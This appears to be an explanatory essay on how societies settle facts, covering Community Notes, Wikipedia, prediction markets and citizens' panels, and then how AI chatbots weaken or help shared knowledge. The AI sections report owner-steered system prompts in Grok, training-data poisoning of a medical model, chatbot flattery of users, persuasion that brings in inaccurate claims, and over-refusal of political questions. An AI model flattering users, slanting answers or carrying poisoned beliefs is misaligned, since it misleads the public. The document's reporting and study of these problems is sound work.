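For Note A, the model gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 in the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 in the smaller one. A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear, so X shows Note B, although Note A is more popular. The other terms don't count towards that score, because leniency describes the rater and the viewpoint term measures approval a note gets just for taking a rater's side. X also runs other checks, one of which blocks notes with a strong viewpoint score.

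The program lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, as if each had started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. By the formula in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), Note B would need 72 ratings to appear, since 0.45 × 72/(72 + 9) is about 0.40. A note that everyone rated helpful would need only 12.

Bridging protects against partisan errors much better than against shared ones, because agreement between camps is good evidence when their biases differ. Suppose each camp approves 80 percent of accurate notes, 60 percent of inaccurate notes that appeal to its bias, and 10 percent of other inaccurate notes. A camp is then only 1.3 times as likely (0.8/0.6) to approve an accurate note as an inaccurate one that appeals to its bias. If the camps judge independently, approval from both is about 11 times as likely (0.64/0.06) for an accurate note as for an inaccurate one that appeals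 to only one camp. But if the inaccurate note appeals to both camps, the ratio is only 1.8 (0.64/0.36).

### What the notes have achieved

The notes that appear are mostly good. Reviewers including an infectious disease doctor and a virologist found 97 percent of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines accurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey experiment, people who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

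However, X shows only about 10 percent of the Community Notes that users write, and that share has mostly been falling since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30 percent of the notes X displayed up to July 2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in.

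Many notes on X go unpublished because too few people rate them. Laprevotte looked at unpublished notes that fell short only on the helpfulness score, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. He proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes but missed a quarter of the notes X published. Raters judged the added notes about as helpful as the missed ones.

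Notes also arrive late, after an average of 26 hours in data up to January 2025. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by 46 percent, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 12 percent. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found a larger reduction in spread, 62 percent, and roughly doubled odds that the user would delete the post. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in users' misleading posts after they had received a note.

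Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found dozens of X posts with false claims about the elections. X's Community Notes failed to flag 93 percent of the claims (The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026)). NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure may not hold for election falsehoods in general.

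People also doubt things that are true, and the notes can't help with that. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. Only 3.3 percent carried a visible note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true about half the time, but X's rules don't allow it to display notes confirming that a post is accurate. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes anyway.

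### Copies of the system, and its blind spot

In 2025 Meta replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with a version of Community Notes. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and reported that its 1.4 million US contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is about one published note for every 28 contributors.

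Meta says Community Notes now label twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers did, but the notes appear on different posts. Among posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked, 20.5 percent of those on X had notes, compared with only 3.0 percent of those on Instagram (Mantzarlis (2026), *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). In the month before the midterms, about a quarter of 6,519 notes on Meta's platforms concerned US politics, and many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact (Mantzarlis (2026), *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).

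The model also gives each person a single viewpoint score, which may be too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 213 million ratings and found that raters divided along two separate scales. One runs from left to right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second scale, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

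Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But if Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second scale correctly, notes rarely appear where people disagree about whether to believe a health agency, which is where a shared answer is hardest to find. A second viewpoint score would measure this division, but X would still have to decide whether to show a note that only people who trust institutions find helpful.

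An organised minority can also abuse the system. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. X has since worked with Stanford researchers to look for weaknesses, and changed its algorithm before they published their results in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). The platform's owner could also rig the rules. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders would have a good chance of noticing, but Meta publishes only a list of the previous day's successful notes.

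The volunteers also rely on existing sources. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 7 percent of helpful English notes cited professional fact-checkers, compared with 1 percent of unhelpful ones. Notes on posts linked to a wider conspiracy theory were especially likely to cite them. Many other notes cite news reports, research or Wikipedia. This remains true even though AI now helps write the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one program from X's own team produced 52 percent of the notes that raters found helpful in June 2026.

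Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its decisions, pointed to the same dependence in March 2026. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. It also advised leaving out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until Meta could show that contributors were safe. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta agreed only in part to a recommendation that it report regularly on how it applies such criteria.

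### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors settle disputes by arguing until they reach a rough consensus, without a scoring formula. Three rules limit what they can argue for. Articles must represent published views fairly, readers must be able to check claims against reliable sources, and editors may not add their own research. A resident who tested her tap water and found solvent in it couldn't add the result to her town's article until a newspaper or journal had reported it. The essay *Misinformation Is No Excuse for Failing Institutions* concludes that Wikipedia can only be as good as the organisations that produce its sources.

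Wikipedia editors who disagree about a change are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page. Anyone who undoes other people's edits more than three times in a day risks a block. If the argument continues, either side can ask uninvolved editors to comment, and one of them closes the discussion by judging the arguments according to Wikipedia's policies rather than counting votes. An elected committee can ban people for bad conduct but doesn't decide what articles say. Editors also judge sources collectively, and in 2017 they decided that the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable.

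In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to compare 42 Wikipedia science entries with those in Encyclopaedia Britannica. They found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Britannica disputed the method. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that Wikipedia's articles on US politics leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's, but the difference was smaller in articles with many revisions. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that articles with politically mixed editors tended to be higher quality. This supports Rauch's view that biased people can produce good work if their biases differ.

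Small Wikipedia editions have fewer people to provide that mixture. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia. They blocked editors who objected, and articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist wartime government. In 2013 the country's education minister advised pupils to use other sources.

The recovery began when Wikipedia's wider community banned a leading administrator from every edition in 2020. An investigation uncovered fake accounts used in local votes, and Croatian editors removed other members of the group. Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill compared the case with the Serbian Wikipedia, which faced similar pressure but largely escaped. They think the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it was an attractive target, was slow to open its administration to newcomers, and relied more on personal relationships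 than on formal rules.

Wikipedia as a whole has no higher community to rescue it, and governments have begun to put pressure on it. In 2024 an Indian court made the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, take down an article about a lawsuit against the foundation, though India's supreme court reversed the order the next year. In 2025 a US federal prosecutor questioned the foundation's tax exemption, and two Republicans in Congress demanded identifying details of editors whom Wikipedia had disciplined. Elon Musk also launched an AI-written rival, Grokipedia, that year. Demands for editors' identities may be the most serious threat, because a government that knows who the editors are can punish them, as Argentina's government punished independent economists.

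### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as one dollar, if an event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the event has an 80 percent chance of happening, she can expect to make 20 cents on average by buying it. Purchases push the price up, so the price comes to reflect what traders know, weighted by how much they bet.

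Markets have done fairly well at predicting which scientific findings will replicate. Michael Gordon, Anna Dreber and colleagues pooled four projects covering 103 findings and reported in 2021 that market prices correctly predicted the outcome 73 percent of the time. A survey of the participants did almost as well, at 71 percent, so most of the accuracy seems to have come from asking informed people rather than from having them bet.

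Those markets worked because another laboratory repeated each study and everyone accepted its result as the basis for payment. Nobody can repeat the origin of Covid-19 in this way. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and that an official body would confirm an escape only a quarter of the time if it had happened, and never if it hadn't. A contract that pays $1 on official confirmation is then worth 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 cents. Anyone who read that price as the probability of an escape would estimate 5 percent instead of 20.

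Rivals can instead agree on a judge. Saar Wilf, the founder of the company Rootclaim, bet $100,000 that Covid-19 more likely came from a laboratory, and debated Peter Miller for about 15 hours before two judges they had both accepted. In 2024 both judges decided for Miller, who argued for a natural origin. Wilf lost the money, but Rootclaim kept its view and blamed the debate format for the loss.

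The people who decide how a bet pays out can be captured too. Polymarket, a large betting site, settles disputes by a vote among holders of a digital token. Holders earn rewards for voting with the majority, so they have a reason to vote as they expect others to, whether or not that answer is true. In March 2025 a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump paid out as "yes" before any agreement existed. One holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. A few months later, traders who had bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit disputed whether his black jacket and trousers counted as one.

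Manipulators can also distort prices before anyone settles the question. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 online markets and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, although it had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move.

### Citizens' panels and rival scientists

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery to hear evidence, question experts and discuss an issue for several days. In 2019 a project called America in One Room gathered 523 voters near Dallas. The share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return fell from 79 to 40 percent. But these were opinions about policy rather than beliefs about facts, and the other 150 million or so registered voters did not take part.

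Oregon tried to address that objection. From 2010, panels of about 20 to 24 randomly chosen citizens each studied a proposed law before a referendum and wrote a one-page statement, which the state printed in the pamphlet it sends to voters. Kristinn Már and John Gastil found in survey experiments that reading the statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts were awkward for their party. But many voters never heard of the panels. In 2010, 21 of 24 panellists opposed a measure that lengthened some prison sentences, and it passed with 57 percent of the vote.

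Organisers can influence a panel by choosing its witnesses and background papers, and this influence would be hard to detect from the final statement. Letting both campaigns choose witnesses and check the papers helps, as long as both agree to take part. AI mediators may make such discussions cheaper, but somebody still has to supply the evidence.

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each theory predicts. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once household income reached about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. The psychologist Barbara Mellers then helped Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyse the data together. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest people, about 20 percent of the total. The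 older survey had measured unhappiness well but couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness.

That dispute ended well partly because both sides accepted the same data. A larger collaboration tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people. Its results, published in Nature in 2025, contradicted some predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, but the study narrowed the argument because supporters now have to explain specific failures that they had agreed beforehand would count against them.

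### What each method needs people to trust

| Method | Disputes it suits | What people must already trust |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Simple false claims that a link can disprove | The sources that notes cite |
| Wikipedia | Subjects with plenty of published work from different sides | Journals, books and news reports |
| Prediction markets | Events with a clear and early outcome | Whoever declares the outcome |
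| Citizens' panels | Public choices where most voters lack time to study the facts | The witnesses and the organisers |
| Adversarial collaboration | Scientific disputes that new data could settle | The data and whoever collects them |

When Argentina published false inflation figures, a prediction market that paid out on the official rate could have predicted that rate perfectly and still been wrong about prices. Wikipedia's editors could have reported both the official rate and private estimates, but not calculated their own. A Community Note citing a private estimate might not have been shown because the government's supporters rated it unhelpful. A citizens' panel could have heard from Graciela Bevacqua and the minister who removed her, but would still have had to decide whom to believe.

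Crowds, markets and citizens' panels could all have used Alberto Cavallo's online prices once he had published them. People would have had to trust Cavallo, but only to record prices that anyone could look up. A large enough crowd of shoppers could have replaced him by sending in photographs of price tags. Crowds can settle a fact without an authority when many people can each see part of the answer, which isn't the case for a government's deficit or a rare vaccine side effect.

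## How can AI systems weaken shared knowledge?

Someone who wants to check a rumour or a voting deadline can now ask a chatbot. About half of US adults use one, and 60 percent read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew surveys cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

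The evidence that AI systems damage shared knowledge is much stronger for some harms than for others. Researchers have measured slanted answers, persuasion in experiments and mistakes about elections, and conferences have counted a surge in papers. The claims that models will get worse by learning from their own output, or will entrench a society's false beliefs, are still forecasts.

### Steering by the owner

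A company can change a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that its prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI removed the line. An xAI cofounder said Musk was not involved and blamed an employee for changing the prompt without permission, which would mean that a single employee could change the answers every user received.

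Later changes to Grok followed Musk's complaints. In June 2025 Grok answered that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, as several studies have found. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In July xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", and it then answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Both answers could be true, because the first is about deaths and the second is about incidents, but readers would draw opposite conclusions from them.

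The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive prompts. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A business version without these prompts was much more neutral. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A prompt is therefore a fairly crude tool. A model can also favour its owner without an instruction to do so. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, and xAI had to add an instruction to stop this, The Decoder (2025) reported.

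These tests measured what Grok said, and nobody has shown how much its answers changed what users believed. Outsiders caught the February instruction quickly because xAI let users read the prompt. If a company slanted a model during training instead, the prompt would contain no such instruction for outsiders to find.

### An encyclopedia with one author

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 56 percent of the articles carried a notice saying xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. Of the articles without this notice, 11.7 percent cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi site, 42 times.

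Wikipedia can be expected to do well by its own editors' standards, and Triedman works part-time for a company owned by Wikipedia's host. But Wikipedia also did better on independent ratings. Sources with good scores made up 27 percent of its citations, compared with 21 percent of Grokipedia's.

Grokipedia's slant varies by politician rather than simply favouring one party. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program to judge whether each sentence in 1,614 politicians' biographies seemed to come from a supporter of conservatives or of liberals. Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for the most conservative politicians, and further left for the most liberal ones. For example, where Wikipedia just says that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Grokipedia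 gave no detectable extra help to Republicans whose races Musk's political fund had spent money on. The program can't always tell praise from a description of someone's views, so part of the difference may be only that Grokipedia includes more about politicians' views.

Corrections to Grokipedia depend on xAI. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides on them, and by early 2026 it was mostly reviewing its own suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found no decision on any suggestion for more than three months after late April. The reviews have since resumed, according to Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. DiResta and Robertson also report that other chatbots had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026,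 compared with roughly 25 million times for Wikipedia.

### Governments, and a single point of capture

A government can make such steering compulsory. Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu reported in 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent of their questions about Chinese politics, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones when questioned in English, so censored Chinese training text probably isn't the whole explanation. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order is much milder than China's rule, but it lets the government judge what counts as neutral.

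If most people got their news from one AI model, media capture would be much cheaper. The politician in Besley and Prat's model had to pay every newsroom, because any one of them could publish the story. With one AI model, the politician would need to win over only its owner, who could change everyone's answers at once. Users would find the change hard to notice, because each sees only their own conversations.

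Honest mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose five reference works each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10 percent of the time, independently. A majority of them will be wrong on the same question less than 1 percent of the time. If everyone instead uses one equally accurate model, they will all get the same wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and they won't be able to catch the mistake by comparing answers with each other.

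People can currently choose among several chatbots. ChatGPT, the most popular, reaches 44 percent of US adults, according to Pew. Having a choice protects users only if the chatbots make different errors, but many models learn from the same web pages and so may make the same ones.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can change people's political views. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models. Models simply told to be persuasive moved ratings by 8.3 points on average, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed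 about two-fifths of the original effect.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, checkers rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings:

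| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

By these figures, a person would hear about seven false claims per conversation instead of one. The falsehoods don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing. They look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A chatbot could also mislead people by giving only the accurate claims that favour one side, as the tobacco industry did with studies.

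*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and prepared in advance.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
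| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 points |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, so its advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity.

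The biggest doubt about both papers is whether people would have these conversations outside an experiment. Participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is unclear how many people would choose a long political argument with a machine. The experiments on attitudes also measured opinions about policy rather than beliefs about facts, and each person heard only one side. If rival campaigns both used AI, some of the effects might cancel out.

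### Planted falsehoods and model collapse

Someone who doesn't control a model can still plant false material for it to find. A Russian network of websites called Pravda published millions of articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at search engines and chatbots than at human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Later that year Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots about similar claims and found that only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation.

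NewsGuard had picked claims that the network was pushing, which may account for much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda mostly on subjects that better outlets had hardly covered, which researchers call data voids. If this finding is right, reliable sources could prevent much of the harm by publishing on these subjects.

False material can also enter a model's training text. In 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of a medical model's training text with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 fake articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The model then gave 4.8 percent more harmful answers, and standard medical tests didn't reveal the problem. The experiment used a small research model, and companies filter their training text, so it shows only that such an attack is possible.

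AI models may also degrade the text that future models learn from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that when each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, the models get worse with each generation, which they called model collapse. One sequence began with a passage about medieval church architecture, and by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

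When AI models learn from the output of earlier models, rare information disappears early. Suppose 1 percent of human documents mention an unusual theory, and a new model learns from 100 randomly chosen human documents. The chance that none of them mentions the theory is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If that happens and later models learn only from this model's output, the theory is permanently lost.

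But Shumailov's team mostly threw away the human text after the first generation, which real developers have no reason to do. Even keeping a tenth of it made the decline small. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when each generation's text is added to all the earlier text. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations grows as follows, compared with the first generation:

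- replacing the old data: n
- adding to the old data: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64

After ten generations, the error is therefore ten times as large in one case and about one and a half times as large in the other. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reply that if even 1 percent of the training data is poor synthetic data, a model can stop improving as its training set grows. So far, though, new models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. A gradual loss of rare knowledge is more plausible than a general collapse, and would be harder to notice.

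### Flattery and lock-in

Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, and they tended to see the chatbot as unbiased. But the researchers had told those chatbots to flatter, so ordinary ones may have a weaker effect.

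Suppose Ada thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true and Carl thinks it is 40% likely. Each asks a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user seems to think. Both believe the chatbot is right nine times out of ten, so Ada's estimate rises to 93% and Carl's falls to 7%. The same chatbot has pushed them further apart without giving either of them any evidence.

Chatbots can also make people's ideas more alike. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". People who consult a second model may therefore get an answer much like the first.

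*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes how AI models could entrench a false belief across a whole population. Models learn what people believe and repeat it to them, and people take the answer as new evidence for the belief. The next model then learns from people who are more confident. In this account, a false belief becomes locked in only if this loop exists and people trust the model too much.

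A simplified example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose everyone is 60 percent sure of a false claim, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model reports these odds, and people multiply their own odds by them, as if the model had separate evidence. Their odds rise to 2.25. If each new model reports the updated odds and people respond the same way, their odds rise to about 5 with the next model and about 26 with the one after that. Everyone is now 96 percent sure, though no new evidence has come in. As in an information cascade, people have mistaken repeated beliefs for independent evidence.

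Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the range of concepts in users' conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions, which they say partly supports the hypothesis. But the kinds of people using ChatGPT, and their reasons for using it, may also have changed, and a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that users believe anything false. Lock-in therefore remains a forecast, as does the warning in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) that AI feedback loops will crowd out unorthodox views and weaken self-government.

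### More papers than people can check

AI can write papers much faster than people can review them. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions. The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and show the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

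Many of these papers may be good. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) says that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. Computers can also check some proofs line by line, so theoretical computer science may be short of people who understand the results rather than short of correct results.

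Reviewers in other fields have no such help. Suppose half of all submissions are unsound, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the unsound ones. With 800 submissions, 80 unsound papers get through. If submissions rise to 1,665 and hurried reviewers catch only 60 percent, about 330 get through, four times as many.

Something like this may be happening in health research. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues searched for formulaic papers that used a large US health survey to link one factor to one disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Of 28 links involving depression, only 13 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of links researchers had tested. The timing suggests that authors used AI, but doesn't prove it. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or worthless papers, also existed before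 chatbots. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half.

Conferences disagree about whether AI should help review papers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks for ICML, a large machine learning conference, one that bans AI in reviewing and one that allows some uses. AISTATS, a smaller conference, bans AI-written reviews and requires authors to say how they used AI.

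### Ordinary mistakes about elections

Chatbots also get things wrong when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. In October, 14 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

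de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, had found a similar rate in June. They asked six chatbots about voting in ten states, and 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16 percent of the answers left out something a voter needed, such as a required step. In Spanish, only 55 percent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English. All six chatbots usually rejected false claims about election fraud, so they were better at resisting well-known falsehoods than at giving local deadlines.

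States United got a much more encouraging result. It found factual errors in about 7 percent of Google's AI answers and 8 percent of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers from the two systems in early 2026. But its later test covered only three states, while de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. Answers without factual errors could also still be incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one candidate 89 percent of the time, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 percent of all its answers.

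None of these tests shows how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because of a chatbot. Election offices can at least correct this kind of mistake, because each state publishes its own rules, which voters can look up.

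## Can AI systems help people agree on what is true?

The abilities that let a chatbot mislead people can also help it correct them. Researchers have tested AI systems that argue people out of false beliefs, check social media posts, draft statements that people on opposing sides can accept, and look for errors in research. Mathematicians can now use computers to check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

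### Talking people out of false beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds, while others chatted with it about something unrelated. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent, and the effect persisted two months later. The chatbot did not talk people out of believing in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, according to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans* (2024).

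The method also works on beliefs tied to prejudice or party. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and belief fell 13 points further on a 100-point scale than in a control group. A month later, people who had debated the chatbot were still 12 points below where they started, but the control group's belief had also fallen, so only about half the effect remained. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud claims about the 2020 election, in which the strongest deniers changed their minds the most.

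A chatbot has fewer facts to draw on when an event has just happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. In each, the chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the event by about 7 points. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied less on facts and more on reminders that it was too early to tell.

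To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants warned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
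| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Chatbot told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The groups were too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points, so the other features may matter a little. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

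Ordinary text sometimes works as well as a chatbot. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues warned voters about false rumours just before the 2024 US election. An AI-written article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as a chatbot did, and the effect persisted after the vote. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a chatbot corrected misconceptions about psychology better than a textbook passage at first, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant after two months.

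The AI's main advantage may therefore be that it can find a relevant answer to almost anything. Rabb and colleagues looked at the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. Sixty percent of those claims came from only one participant each, so no leaflet could have answered them all.

It is less clear whether people listen to an AI because they think it is neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, with 955 participants, that telling people they were talking to a human expert rather than an AI made no significant difference. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations about Covid-19 worked nearly twice as well when participants thought their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI considered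 it less neutral.

Correcting one belief doesn't necessarily teach people to judge the next claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. They were 21 percent more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by week 4 their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3 percent. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show how people without one would have done.

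All of these results come from people who had agreed to take part in a study. Rabb and colleagues think that outside studies, the main challenge is getting believers to talk to such a chatbot at all.

### Checking posts

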